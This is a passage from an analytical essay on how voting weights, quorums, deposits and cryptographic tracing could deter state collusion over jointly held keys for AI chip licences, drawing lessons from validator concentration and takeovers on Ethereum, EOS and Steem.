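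A higher quorum limits what a powerful member can get passed, even though its veto remains. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites a 2002 study by Leech, which found that the United States has much more power in the IMF than its share of votes suggests, but that its power index falls steeply as the required majority rises. Suppose three holders have 3, 1 and 1 votes. At a quorum of three, the largest can sign alone and has a Banzhaf index of 100%. At four, it needs one partner, and its index is 60%. At five, everyone must sign, and each holder's index is one third. The largest holder can block the others in all three cases.

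### What the weights could reflect

Voting weights based on computing power would favour the United States most. It controlled about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, compared with 15% for China and 5% for the European Union, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). At any quorum up to 75% of the votes, the United States could license its own chips and refuse everyone else's. At 85%, it would need either China's support or that of the European Union and every other country combined. These shares are rounded, and if China's were slightly larger, China would also have a veto at the 85% quorum. The weights would also reward countries for building more of the machines that the agreement is supposed to restrain.

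Weights based on chip production would favour Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. The parties would first have to settle whether Taiwan could hold a key. China claims the island, which does not belong to the IMF or the World Bank, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). Weights based on where companies design chips would shift the advantage back to the United States.

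Weighting votes by population would favour India and China. Together they have more than a third of the world's people, so they could jointly block anything that needed a two-thirds majority. The mathematician and geneticist Lionel Penrose argued in 1946 for weights based on the square root of population. In a country of N voters, the chance that one person's vote decides a national election is roughly proportional to 1/√N. If a country's power in the council grows with √N, the two effects cancel out and citizens of large and small countries have equal influence. A country with 100 times the population of another would get ten times the votes. The calculation assumes that citizens vote independently and that a country's power is proportional to its voting weight, though the case of Luxembourg shows that it may not be.

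One vote per state would favour small countries and anyone able to win over many of them cheaply. In the IMF, which has 191 members, it would raise Ethiopia's share of the votes from 0.09% to about 0.52%. The IMF combines equal and weighted voting by giving every member the same number of basic votes plus votes based on its quota, which is why the United States has a smaller share of the votes than of the quotas. Another way to combine them is to require both a majority of the weighted votes and a majority of states.

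Designers who know how much power each holder should have still need to find weights that produce it. *On the inverse power index problem* (2012) presents exact algorithms for this task, which is difficult because power does not rise in proportion to votes. The weights may also be hard to revise. China's share of world output grew from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, but it has only 6.4% of IMF quotas, and the United States can veto any change. The Congressional Research Service describes China's frustration over this as a widely cited motive for its creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. Countries' shares of computing power may change faster than their shares of economic output. And if the chips' public key is fixed, a state that lost votes could still combine its old key shares with other old ones.

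### When some coalitions never form

Critics usually object that power indices ignore politics. The Banzhaf index treats every coalition as equally likely, and the Shapley–Shubik index treats every order of joining as equally likely, even though governments have allies and rivals. In the system with 4, 4 and 1 votes, the small holder's index is one third, but that holder decides every vote if the two large holders always oppose each other and none if they always agree.

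Defenders of the indices reply that voting rules outlast alliances. Designers cannot know who will be allied in 20 years, so it makes sense to measure how much power the rules alone give each member. This is a good reason to use an index when comparing rules, but the index doesn't predict who will control a particular set of keys.

Some findings follow from the list of winning coalitions alone, with no assumption about which coalitions are likely. Whatever the alliances, Luxembourg could not have changed a result, and the United States has its IMF veto. For a chip agreement, that list is more useful than the percentages because it shows exactly which groups could sign or block.

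Designers can then add known alliances by treating each bloc as one holder with all its members' votes. Looser ties, which make holders likely to agree but don't commit them to it, are harder to include. With nine equal holders and a quorum of five, each has an index of one ninth. If five of them form an alliance that votes as its majority decides, each ally's index rises to one fifth. The other four still have their keys but can't use them to change the result.

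## When collusion pays, and how to raise its price

Holders with enough keys to sign something forbidden will do it only if they expect to gain more than they risk, and the rules of an agreement can change both amounts.

### The colluders' calculation

Suppose a group of holders would gain G from wrongful signing and spend C arranging it, including side payments to reluctant members. If the chance of exposure is P and the group would lose F if exposed, collusion pays when G − C is greater than P × F. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, trace this model of deterrence to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 weighed an offender's gain against the expected penalty.

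Inspectors may expose a colluding group, or a member may betray it. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of finding out, and each colluder has a 5% chance of talking, independently of the others. A group of three then has about a 23% chance of exposure (1 − 0.9 × 0.95³), a group of five 30%, and a group of seven 37%. If the penalty for exposure is 100, raising the quorum from three to seven raises the group's expected penalty from 23 to 37 and splits the gain among more members. But allies who depend on one another are less likely to talk than strangers, so a high quorum deters a bloc less than these figures suggest.

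Governments that already deal with each other daily would probably find it easy to coordinate, and a chip agreement could not stop them from talking. In *ETHTID*, Stengele, Raiber and colleagues (2021) built a system in which a council shares a decryption key and releases it on a set date. They acknowledge that they cannot prevent the council's members from communicating in private, and rely on deposits to keep them honest.

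Lin and colleagues calculate that each deposit must be at least G/k, where G is the colluding group's total gain and k is the number of holders needed to sign. This applies if all holders post the same amount, every colluder loses their deposit, and the total gain doesn't depend on how many holders collude. A gain of 15 calls for deposits of 5 in a 3-of-5 system, 3 in a 5-of-7 system and about 2.1 in a 7-of-9 system. The calculation assumes that the penalty reaches everyone who profits. If investigators can trace only the holders whose shares made the signature, others can share the gain without risking their deposits.

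### Paying a colluder to expose the others

In *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems*, Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag (2019) try to prevent collusion among key holders by making it profitable to report. An escrow service that follows fixed rules, such as a program on a blockchain, holds a deposit for each key share. Any participant can send the service proof of collusion. In a k-of-n system, the service then takes all n deposits, pays k − 1 of them to whoever reported first and destroys the rest.

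Suppose each share in a 5-of-7 system carries a deposit of $10 million. Party A controls two shares and party B controls three, so together they can sign. Collusion would earn them $14 million, which they would split in proportion to their shares. The table shows what each would gain or lose, in millions of dollars. If both report, each is equally likely to be first, so the figures for that case are averages.

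| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A +5.6, B +8.4 | A −20, B +10 |
| A reports | A +20, B −30 | A 0, B −10 |

Whatever B does, A is better off reporting, and the same is true of B. Each can foresee the other's betrayal, so neither has a reason to start colluding. In general, Yakira and colleagues show that if the prize is less than (k − 2)/2 deposits, two parties can collude only if each has put up at least k/2 deposits. Here, that means that if the prize is less than $15 million, each party must have put up at least 2.5 deposits, and A has put up only two. The same reasoning applies to a larger conspiracy, because each member can treat all the others as a single opponent.

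A party has less incentive to report collusion as it holds more keys, because more of the deposits destroyed would be its own. A party that holds a whole quorum has no accomplice who could betray it. The model treats participants with the same interests as one party, so a close alliance may count as one even if each member guards its own key.

Two features of the scheme would be hard to carry over to chip keys. First, the evidence does not show who colluded, so innocent participants lose their deposits too. In the example, the holders of the other two shares would lose $20 million between them, and few governments would join on those terms. Second, cheating is easier to prove in the paper's main example, a lottery whose organisers jointly sign to produce the winning number, because any signature made before ticket sales close is evidence of it. A forbidden chip licence looks just like a permitted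 one until someone finds out what the chip was computing.

### Colluders can post deposits too

The colluders can respond with a contract of their own, in which each puts up a deposit and all of them lose their deposits if anyone reports. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) calls this "smart collusion" and proves that no reward scheme is safe against it if the deposits are large enough. Anonymous reporting does not help, because the contract can take everyone's deposit without identifying who reported. The result holds even with a proof that names every colluder.

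A well-designed scheme can force colluders to put up much more money than the honest system does. Suppose collusion in a 5-of-7 system earns each of five colluders 2 units, and each of the seven holders has deposited slightly more than 3 units. If exactly one colluder reports, it receives all seven deposits. If two or more report, the scheme destroys the deposits, so the colluders cannot all report and share the reward.

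After a single report, each of the other four colluders has gained 2 and lost slightly more than 3. To compensate them fully, the colluders' own contract would have to take more than 4 from the one who reported. It can take only what that colluder has deposited with it, so counter-deposits of 4 or less per colluder are too small to sustain the collusion. In general, with k colluders, each unit that holders deposit beyond their individual gain from collusion protects against counter-deposits of k − 1 units per colluder.

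This multiplier is large when many participants must collude. Kelkar and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 participants, all of whom must collude, an extra $1,000 each would withstand counter-deposits of up to about $1 million. With a quorum of five, the multiplier is only four. Allied governments also have counter-deposits, in effect, before any conspiracy begins, because a state that exposed its military protector could lose that protection, which may be worth far more than four times anything the state had in escrow. Rewards for betrayal are therefore likely to work better among holders with few ties to one another than within an alliance.

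### A leaked key pays in every later period

Wrongful signing can mean issuing one forbidden licence or handing over the ability to issue more. A forbidden licence expires, but if a quorum of holders sells its key shares, the buyer can sign new licences for as long as chips accept that key.

Lin and colleagues calculate the penalty needed to deter such a sale. In their model, a coalition sells once, pays a single penalty and then takes no further part in the system. Let v be what the buyer's access is worth to the coalition in each period. The coalition values a gain one period later at a fraction δ of its present value, a gain two periods later at δ², and so on. If the key never expires, the sale is worth

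S = v + δv + δ²v + …

Multiplying S by δ gives the same series without its first term, so δS = S − v and S = v/(1 − δ). The penalty deters the sale if and only if it is at least S. A designer who considered only one period's gain would set the penalty at v, which is far too low.

With v = 1 and δ = 0.95, the required penalty is 20. If the system changes its keys every four periods, a leaked key works for at most four, and the required penalty falls to 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³, or about 3.7. It never exceeds 4, however patient the coalition is. Without key changes, the required penalty grows without limit as the coalition becomes more patient. For example, if licences last a week and a government discounts the future at 5% a year, δ is about 0.999 and the penalty must be about 1,040 times the weekly gain, or 20 years of gains.

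An uncertain penalty has to be larger still. In an example by Lin and colleagues, access is worth $50,000 per period, investigators have a 40% chance of tracing the sale, and the fine is $500,000, so the expected penalty is $200,000. With δ at 0.95, that is just enough to deter the sale of a key that lasts four periods, which requires about $185,500. Deterring the sale of a permanent key would require an expected penalty of $1 million, five times as much.

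In Petrie's design, the off-switch's public key is built permanently into the circuit, so keys on existing chips cannot be changed. A leaked key would remain useful until the chips wore out or became obsolete. For one variant of the design, Petrie allows for daily licences over five years. Over that period, ignoring discounting, the penalty would have to be 1,825 times the daily gain.

Petrie proposes separate keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief with one key can unlock only one batch. With ten equal batches, this cuts the value of a stolen key to a tenth. Separate keys do less against collusion if the same holders have shares of all ten, because a quorum willing to sell one key can sell the rest. To limit what a coalition can sell, different groups would have to control different batches.

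Another option is to keep each share inside a module that signs only for the current period. Lin and colleagues warn that even if the share can't be copied, a holder could hand over the whole module. The system would also have to replace the modules once a leak became public. Their calculation assumes that sellers are removed as key holders after the sale. If nobody can identify the sellers, they will receive the replacement keys or modules and can sell those too. The system therefore needs a way to trace leaks as well as replace keys.

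### When defection pays for a state

Some states might break an agreement in order to win an AI race rather than to make money. Aarne and Petrie model two rival states or blocs that have agreed to restrain AI development. Each can keep the agreement, which is worth 1 to each side, or secretly defect. Once one side discovers the other's defection, the agreement collapses and both race.

U(W) is the value of winning that race without a catastrophe. P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI. P(W|D) is the chance that the first side to defect wins. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Multiplying the three terms gives the expected value of defecting, so neither side gains by it when

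U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest values of 1.5 for U(W) and 10% for P(doom). They chose 10% partly because the median researcher in a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. With these values, defection pays only if a defecting state's chance of winning, P(W|D), is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would make so high a chance very unlikely.

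The same condition implies that defection is never worthwhile once P(doom) is high enough. Since P(W|D) cannot exceed 1, even a state certain of winning would gain nothing by defecting if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) were below 1, or equivalently if P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/U(W), which is correct only when U(W) is 2.

| Value of winning, U(W) | Chance of winning above which defection pays, if P(doom) is 10% | Danger above which defection never pays, 1 − 1/U(W) | Printed threshold, 1/U(W) |
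|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 37% | 67% | 33% |

The printed formula implies that a more valuable prize takes less danger to deter defection, when it should take more. If U(W) is 3 and P(doom) is 40%, the formula implies that nobody would defect, but a state sure of winning could expect 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 from defecting, compared with 1 from keeping the agreement. This doesn't affect the 0.74 result, which comes directly from the stability condition.

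Jointly held keys could make defection more tempting than in the example with a 0.74 chance of winning. A colluding quorum can license its own chips and refuse licences to its rivals, so the rivals cannot simply rejoin the race with the chips they have. If the colluders' chance of winning is close to 1 and U(W) is 1.5, the danger must exceed about 33% to deter them, compared with 10% in that example.

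The model also makes agreements look too stable because it treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. Most states would rather lose. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 0.74 threshold would fall to about 0.68. Concessions would make agreements more stable. If sharing the benefits of AI raised the value of keeping the agreement from 1 to 1.2, the threshold would rise from 0.74 to 0.89.

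The model has only two players, so it fits a contest between two blocs better than a council of seven or nine holders. Several colluding holders would have to divide the prize, and each might worry that the strongest would keep it. A holder with no AI industry has no chance of winning the race, so its decision depends on what others offer or threaten. The model leaves out side payments and the possibility that an accomplice might reveal the plan.

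### What cryptography can reveal

Penalties depend on evidence, and the most direct evidence comes from accountable signatures, which show which holders signed. A list of separate signatures does this, and so do some threshold signatures. Penalties could then apply to the five holders who approved a forbidden licence and not to the other two. But someone outside the conspiracy has to see the signature, and holders could send a licence straight to a hidden data centre where nobody else would inspect it. A holder whose signature was discovered could also claim that a thief had used its key.

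Traceable secret sharing is meant to deter holders from selling their shares. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical buyer who advertises for shares of a secret kept on several servers. The buyer pays each server well and uses an elaborate cryptographic procedure to guarantee it immunity. A traceable scheme undermines this guarantee, because a server that sells its share risks leaving evidence that identifies it. For chip keys, tracing would help against the kind of leak that yields a gain in every later period. It would not catch holders who used their own shares to sign forbidden licences, because they would have sold nothing to trace.

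Colluders might also rebuild the secret together without selling anything. *Mempool Privacy* (2023), a study of systems that hide pending blockchain transactions until their order is settled, explains why this is harder to punish than signing two conflicting statements. Conflicting signatures can be detected and traced to the signer, so the threat of losing a deposit can deter them, but decrypting transactions too early may leave no evidence that it happened or of who did it.

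In 2024, Dziembowski, Faust, Lizurej and Mielniczuk proposed "secret sharing with snitching" to deal with such hidden cooperation. Any illegal reconstruction of the secret gives someone a proof that can be used to punish the colluders. The hard case is multiparty computation, in which people calculate a result together without showing one another their inputs. Colluders could use it to learn about the secret while trying to prevent anyone from obtaining the proof. The security argument relies on an idealised model of what colluders can compute this way.

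Even a proof is of little use if the person who has it stays loyal to the group. According to an abstract published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025), the guarantee holds only while there is no large coalition of parties who trust each other. A close military alliance could be such a coalition. Snitching also targets holders who rebuild the secret, and a threshold signature never requires rebuilding it. Holders who used the normal signing procedure to approve a forbidden licence would not trigger the snitching mechanism.

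A public log of every signature would help in some of these cases, because a secret licence would be missing from the log and so would be evidence against its signers. Kelkar and colleagues describe how a recipient can prove that it has a valid signature missing from the log, without revealing the signature or its own identity. With an ordinary threshold signature, this proves that at least k holders took part but not which ones, whereas an accountable signature would also identify them.

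The log works only if the recipient of a secret licence, or someone with access to the recipient's records, discloses it. Chips could instead reject any licence that lacked a signed receipt from the log. This would make secret licences much harder to issue, but it would complicate the small circuits that check licences, and it would give the log's operator a veto over every licence.

### Refusing leaves no signature

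These methods trace signatures, leaked shares or reconstructed secrets. A coordinated refusal to sign produces none of these, so the methods cannot prove that one occurred. A holder who refuses can say that the request never arrived or that its reply was lost.

Blockchain researchers have studied the same problem among validators, the members who vote on which transactions a network accepts. If enough of them stop voting, the network stalls. *Babylon* (2022) proves that, without extra trust assumptions, a proof-of-stake network protected against conflicting decisions cannot guarantee that it can identify even one culprit for a stall. This is true even if messages always arrive within a known time. Someone who examines the records later cannot tell whether one validator stayed silent or the others ignored its messages.

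A service that records when messages were sent does not necessarily solve this. *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (2022) shows that culprits can still escape blame if they make up half or more of the validators, unless the network uploads its full blocks of transactions to the service. *Accountable Liveness* (2025) makes blame possible by adding assumptions about how reliably messages travel. It treats a transaction as stalled once the transaction misses a deadline and provides "certificates of guilt" against the validators responsible. *SoK* (2026), a survey of a family of blockchain protocols, points out that this makes a stall punishable but does not get the network moving again.

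Chip licences might be an easier case, because the holders are few and well known and could have days to answer. Each request could go into a public log with a deadline, and each holder could post either its part of the signature or a written refusal. If the log contained the full requests and replies, and all sides trusted it, everyone could see when a holder had failed to answer.

Deciding whether a refusal was wrongful is harder. Three holders who secretly agreed to block a rival's licence could look just like three who independently judged it dangerous. An agreement governing the keys could require holders to approve routine renewals and to give reasons for refusing anything else, but colluders can invent them.

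Yakira and colleagues would have the escrow service destroy all deposits if too few participants cooperate to produce a signature. Someone who wanted to stop the system by bribery would then have to compensate enough participants to block a signature. In their lottery example, with 250 participants and deposits of 10,000 each, collusion pays only if one party controls at least 113 participants, which takes deposits of 1.13 million. Stopping the system takes only 25 refusals, so it costs 250,000. For chip keys, such a penalty could push honest holders into signing a licence they believed was dangerous to save their own deposits.

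### Can anyone punish a state?

The main objection to all these schemes is that nobody can fine a sovereign state the way a court fines a company. A great power can ignore a court, and a rich government may regard a fine as an acceptable price for a military advantage. The deterrence results assume that someone can impose the penalties, and they come from mathematical models rather than tests with governments.

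Deposits avoid the need to collect a fine afterwards. Proof-of-stake networks, for example, destroy some or all of a validator's deposit if it breaks certain rules. But the deposits needed to deter states could be enormous. If a colluding quorum stood to gain $100 billion, Yakira and colleagues' condition would require deposits of more than $67 billion per holder in a 5-of-7 system, and more than $40 billion in a 7-of-9 system. Many states could not afford this. The money would also have to be held somewhere, and a government with power over that place could threaten to freeze it during an unrelated dispute. Deposits seem better suited to deterring small bribes than an attempt to dominate AI.

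Loyal holders could punish a colluding state by withholding licences for its chips. But if five holders collude in a 5-of-7 system, the two loyal holders can't stop them from licensing their own chips and are too few to sign anything themselves. The penalty works only if the colluders are too few to form a quorum and the loyal holders still have one. For example, six loyal holders could punish one that had sold its signature. Aarne and Petrie suggest a narrower use, denying licences to chips that a government says have gone missing. This would help show that the government was not secretly using them, without shutting down its other machines.

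Expelling a holder faces the same problem, because colluders with a quorum can vote against their own removal. Its effect also depends on whether the expelled holder's key share still works, which depends on the membership rules. But as a deterrent, the threat of losing a valuable seat has an advantage over a deposit. Lin and colleagues find that as colluders become more patient, the value of a leaked key that benefits them forever outgrows a one-time loss, including a loss of reputation, but not the loss of regular benefits. If a seat gives its holder a benefit v in each period, for instance through access to shared computing power, losing the seat means losing v/(1 − δ), which grows with patience at the same rate as the value of the leak.

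Exposure could lead to punishment without a court or a quorum. Other governments could impose sanctions, stop supplying chips or abandon their own restraint. In Lin and colleagues' model, a penalty for every period in which the leaked key remains useful is enough to deter collusion if it at least equals the gain in that period. Sanctions that lasted as long as the forged licences worked would come close to this. However, the countries imposing them would also be harmed, and would have to believe the evidence and stay united for years.

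It may be impossible to fine a state, but the people who carry out its decisions can still expose it. Any official who operates the signing equipment, or engineer who installs licences in data centres, might be able to prove that a licence was missing from the public log. Kelkar and colleagues show that rewards for proof of collusion can be especially effective when a customer has the proof and the service providers' deposits stay in place indefinitely. To keep the customer quiet, the colluders would have to lock up its counter-deposit forever, which would probably cost the customer more than the secretly provided service was worth. A government has harsher ways to silence its own staff, including prison, so a reward for them would have to come with a safe place to live abroad.

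## Validator concentration and cartels in proof-of-stake networks

Proof-of-stake networks have tested shared signing power for years, with real money at risk and some attempts at takeover. Their validators vote to extend a common record, usually of payments, and each validator's voting power is proportional to its deposit, called its stake. If a validator signs two conflicting versions of the record, the network destroys some or all of that validator's stake, a penalty called slashing.

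On Ethereum, one of the largest proof-of-stake networks, a randomly chosen validator proposes a block of transactions every 12 seconds and others vote on it. Once validators with two thirds of the stake have voted for the record, it becomes final and the software will not reverse it.

### What a third, a half and two thirds of the stake can do

The two-thirds rule is a quorum, so the same arithmetic applies here as for key holders. If k is two thirds of n, a group with about a third of the votes can block a decision or split the network. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a guide on Ethereum's website, describes what a dishonest group could do with different shares of the votes.

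| Share of stake | What the group can do | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Just over a third | Stop the record becoming final, or make two conflicting versions final | Shrinking the deposits of silent validators; slashing double-signers |
| Over half | Exclude chosen transactions and reorder recent blocks | Users adopt a different version |
| Two thirds | Make any version final and reverse past payments | Users adopt a different version |

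A group with 34% of the stake can split the network by voting for two conflicting versions of the chain. If half of the honest 66% sees one version first and half sees the other, each version gets 34% + 33% = 67%. The group also needs some control over when messages arrive. It would lose its whole deposit, because the penalty for double-signing rises when many validators do it together.

By contrast, when Ethereum's record stops becoming final, the network gradually shrinks the deposits of validators who aren't voting with the majority, until the rest hold two thirds of the stake again. This "inactivity leak" costs little for a group barely large enough to block finality. If 34% of the stake goes silent, it has to shrink to 33% of the original total, half of the active 66%, so the group loses about 3% of its money. If 40% goes silent, it has to shrink to 30%, and the group loses a quarter.

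Even a group with two thirds of the stake cannot spend other people's ether, the network's currency, because every user's software rejects transactions that lack the owner's signature.

EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026) reports that validators had locked up 43.8 million ether by the end of September 2026. At the October price of $2,356 given in EconoTimes' *Bitmine Reports 86% of Ether Holdings Staked, Nears 5% Supply Goal* (2026), a third of that ether is worth about $34 billion and half about $52 billion. An exchange or staking service can gather votes without spending that much, because its customers supply the ether.

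### Who holds the stake

Ethereum has about 881,000 validators, but one company can run thousands of them. *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship* (Jiang, Yeo and Wen, 2026) lists the largest stakers by name.

| Name | Share of stake | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Lido (staking service) | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| Binance (exchange) | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| ether.fi (staking service) | 5.2% | 35.8% |
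| Coinbase (exchange) | 4.5% | 40.3% |
| Kraken (exchange) | 3.8% | 44.1% |
| Figment (validator operator) | 3.7% | 47.8% |
| Blockdaemon (validator operator) | 2.7% | 50.5% |

On these figures, the three largest names together account for more than a third of the stake, and the seven largest for more than half. But a name may refer to the brand that collects the ether, the operator that runs the validators and signs with their keys, or the owner of the ether.

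Lido is a brand whose validators are run by many operators. At the end of 2025, 36 professional operators ran 91% of its stake, and each had about 0.71% of Ethereum's validators, according to Lido. Coinbase is both a brand and an operator. Coinbase's *Ethereum Validator Performance Report Q2 2026* states that its validators hold 12.16% of all stake. That is nearly three times the share listed under its name, probably because it also runs validators for institutions that the list counts elsewhere. Figment likewise reports that its validators hold 6.26%. Bitmine, an investment company, is mainly an owner of stake. By 25 October 2026 it had staked 5.2 million ether, about 12% of all staked ether. In March, when it had staked 3.14 million, only about 101,700 was on its own validator network, The Defiant reported.

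The number of parties needed to block Ethereum therefore depends on whether Lido counts as one party or several. If Lido is one party, Lido and the validators Coinbase runs together hold more than a third of the stake. If Lido's operators are independent, it takes five other parties (Coinbase, Binance, Figment, ether.fi and Kraken). If we use only the shares in Jiang and colleagues' full top ten, it takes all nine entities other than Lido, plus one of Lido's operators. The figures come from different months and may count some ether twice, but the range of two to ten comes mostly from how parties are defined.

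Will Shannon, who manages Lido's relations with operators, argues in Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026) that exchanges are the greater danger because a few in-house teams run their validators. Shannon has an interest in saying so, and Sandmark's figure of 30% for Coinbase, Kraken and Binance looks high. The list gives them 16.6%, or about 24% with Coinbase's own count. The distinction is still sound. Someone who wanted Lido's validators to sign something forbidden would have to win over either dozens of companies or the holders of Lido's governance token, who can't sign blocks but decide how many validators each operator gets.

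### Why stake concentrates

Ethereum's rules make it hard to stake alone. Four Pillars, a research firm, points to the minimum deposit of 32 ether (about $75,000 in October 2026), the inability to use staked ether, and the lack of a built-in way to delegate the work. Liquid staking services removed all three obstacles. As *Market Inefficiency in Cryptoasset Markets* (2026) explains, a customer who deposits ether with Lido immediately receives the same amount of a token called stETH, which represents a claim on the deposit. Lido passes the ether to its operators and keeps 10% of the rewards. The customer can sell or lend the token, and a token becomes more attractive to new customers as more places accept it.

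Large operators also have lower costs per validator. At the 2.63% yield of the third quarter of 2026, a single validator earned about 0.84 ether a year, or roughly $2,000. Someone staking at home has to buy and run a computer out of that sum, while Lido's operators average 381 validators per machine. The yield was 2.81% a quarter earlier, and it falls as the rewards are spread over more staked ether. *The Financialization of Proof-of-Stake* (2026) models institutions that stake to hedge other investments and accept low returns. In the model, they depress the yield until ordinary stakers leave altogether.

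### EOS block producers who voted for one another

EOS uses delegated proof of stake, in which token holders elect a small committee to sign for everyone. The committee has 21 block producers, and 15 of them must confirm each block, so any seven can prevent confirmation and any 15 can approve anything. The producers receive newly issued tokens as pay.

*Understanding the Decentralization of DPoS* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) examined 135 million blocks from June 2018 to August 2020. Only 4.87% of the accounts that had staked tokens ever voted, and the richest 5% of voters held more than 95% of the voters' stake. After May 2019, proxies (accounts that vote on behalf of others) held nearly 70% of the voting weight. Although 615 accounts stood for election, only about 25 served in a typical month, and about ten served for more than 600 of the 790 days.

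The researchers looked for candidates who voted for each other within seven days, directly or through proxies. Direct exchanges appeared mainly in June 2018, among well-known producers. In May 2019, four candidates all exchanged votes with one another through proxies. A wider search for unusually dense voting among candidates found 11 suspected gangs, which included 24 of the 26 accounts accused of trading votes in an earlier report. A separate search found 53 proxies that a single account had created, all voting for the same candidate.

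None of this proves that anyone paid for votes. The accounts are pseudonymous, and some mutual support had an innocent explanation. For example, the busiest pair in October 2018 openly ran a proxy together. But the election rules reduced the stake that a colluding bloc needed. Each voter could back up to 30 candidates, and each candidate received the voter's full weight, so a bloc with just over half the votes cast could fill all 21 seats instead of 11. Since voters held half or less of the staked tokens for much of the period, about a quarter of those tokens could have been enough. The winners would also have become harder to vote out over time, because producers who keep their pay become some of the largest stakeholders.

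### The takeover of Steem

Steem, a blockchain for social media, had a similar committee of witnesses. Voters elected 20 of them and could each back up to 30 candidates. Outside researchers doubted the committee's independence before anyone attacked it. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) found that the seats rarely changed hands and suggested that a few big shareholders might control them. *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) credited 892,426 blocks to the stakeholders who had elected the witnesses that produced them, and most went to only a few people.

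*SoK*, a 2024 survey of attacks on organisations run by token votes, reports that Justin Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain Tron, acquired 30% of Steem's tokens in early 2020. The sitting witnesses, Steem's elected validators, froze the tokens before Sun could vote with them. This defended against a takeover, but it also showed that the witnesses could freeze the tokens of any holder they feared.

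Sun then got votes from the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex. On 2 March 2020, they voted with tokens that their customers had deposited for safekeeping, and Sun's candidates took all 20 elected seats. The exchanges withdrew their votes after an outcry and the two sides fought over the seats for weeks, but Sun eventually won control. The exchanges had not bought the tokens and could vote with them only because they held the keys, and most of the customers had not chosen a side.

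The losing side left the network and on 20 March launched a copy called Hive, which kept other users' balances but omitted the tokens Sun had acquired.

### Blocks without Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. The US Treasury sanctioned it on 8 August 2022. Within months, most of Ethereum's blocks came from suppliers that had promised to exclude Tornado Cash transactions.

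The censorship came more from a shared supply chain than from a conspiracy of validators. Most validators get ready-made blocks from specialist builders through intermediaries called relays. A relay shows the validator only a summary of the most profitable block and delivers the contents after the validator has signed, so the validator can't see what has been left out before signing. *SoK*, a 2022 survey of the trade in transaction ordering, reports that one relay, run by the firm Flashbots, carried nearly 80% of Ethereum's blocks late that year. Some relays refused anything linked to Tornado Cash. *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024) cites a monitoring site that put the share of compliant blocks at 79%.

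That figure classifies blocks by their relay's policy, so it includes blocks from which nobody had removed any transactions. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) also found that every relay that promised to comply with sanctions let some sanctioned transactions through, though far fewer than the other relays did.

Tornado Cash users could still get their transactions included after a delay. If 79% of blocks exclude a transaction and the other 21% come at random, the average wait is about five blocks, or one minute. By February 2023, validators had moved towards relays that did not filter, and the share of blocks that excluded these transactions had fallen below half, which cut the average wait to less than two blocks. The shift came two years before the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. To ban the transactions, validators with more than half the stake would have had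 to reject other validators' blocks that contained them.

The sanctions reduced the use of Tornado Cash even though Ethereum would still carry its transactions, because many users were afraid to send them. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) compared the tool's use on three blockchains and found that it fell earliest and most sharply on Ethereum.

### Which remedies worked

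Slashing seems to work against double-signing, the one offence it covers. Coinbase, for instance, reports no double-signing since it began running validators. Slashing did not apply to the other cases, because vote trading on EOS, voting with customers' tokens on Steem and leaving out transactions on Ethereum produced no conflicting signatures.

Large validators might have another reason to stay out of a cartel. In Jiang and colleagues' model, a cartel ignores the blocks of everyone outside it and shares their rewards. Excluding too many validators would attract attention and lower the currency's price, so the cartel has to be large. If validators join in random order, some big ones will be left out and lose all their rewards, part of which will go to small members. In simulations with Ethereum's actual stakes, big validators as a group earned less than if everyone had behaved honestly once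 the cartel had to include more than about 58% of validators. This result depends on the random order, because big validators who agreed to join first would face little risk of exclusion. The paper does not settle that case.

Limits on stake have worked where one body allocates the stake. Lido aims to keep each professional operator below 1% of Ethereum's validators, and has done so by allocating deposits almost equally. Another of its limits has held back small operators. A programme open to independent operators could hold no more than 3% of Lido's stake until September 2025, when token holders raised the limit to 5%. The programme reached the new limit by December.

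A limit written into the network would be easy to evade, because one owner can open many accounts. *Your Loss is My Gain* (2026) proves a related result about the lottery that chooses who proposes each block. If the network takes chances away from a cheating account without knowing who owns the other accounts, it must either risk giving those chances to another of the cheater's accounts or leave some slots without a proposer.

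Voluntary limits have hardly been tested. Coinbase has promised never to operate more than 30% of the stake, but it operates less than 15%. Lido held 32.5% in May 2022. Fortune (2022) reported criticism that it was gaining too much control, and some Ethereum users campaigned to keep it below a third. By June 2026 its share had fallen to 20.7%, but this is weak evidence of self-restraint, because Four Pillars attributes the fall to growth elsewhere. The ether staked through Lido more than doubled over that period, from 4.1 to 8.6 million, while these figures imply that the total staked grew from about 13 to 42 million.

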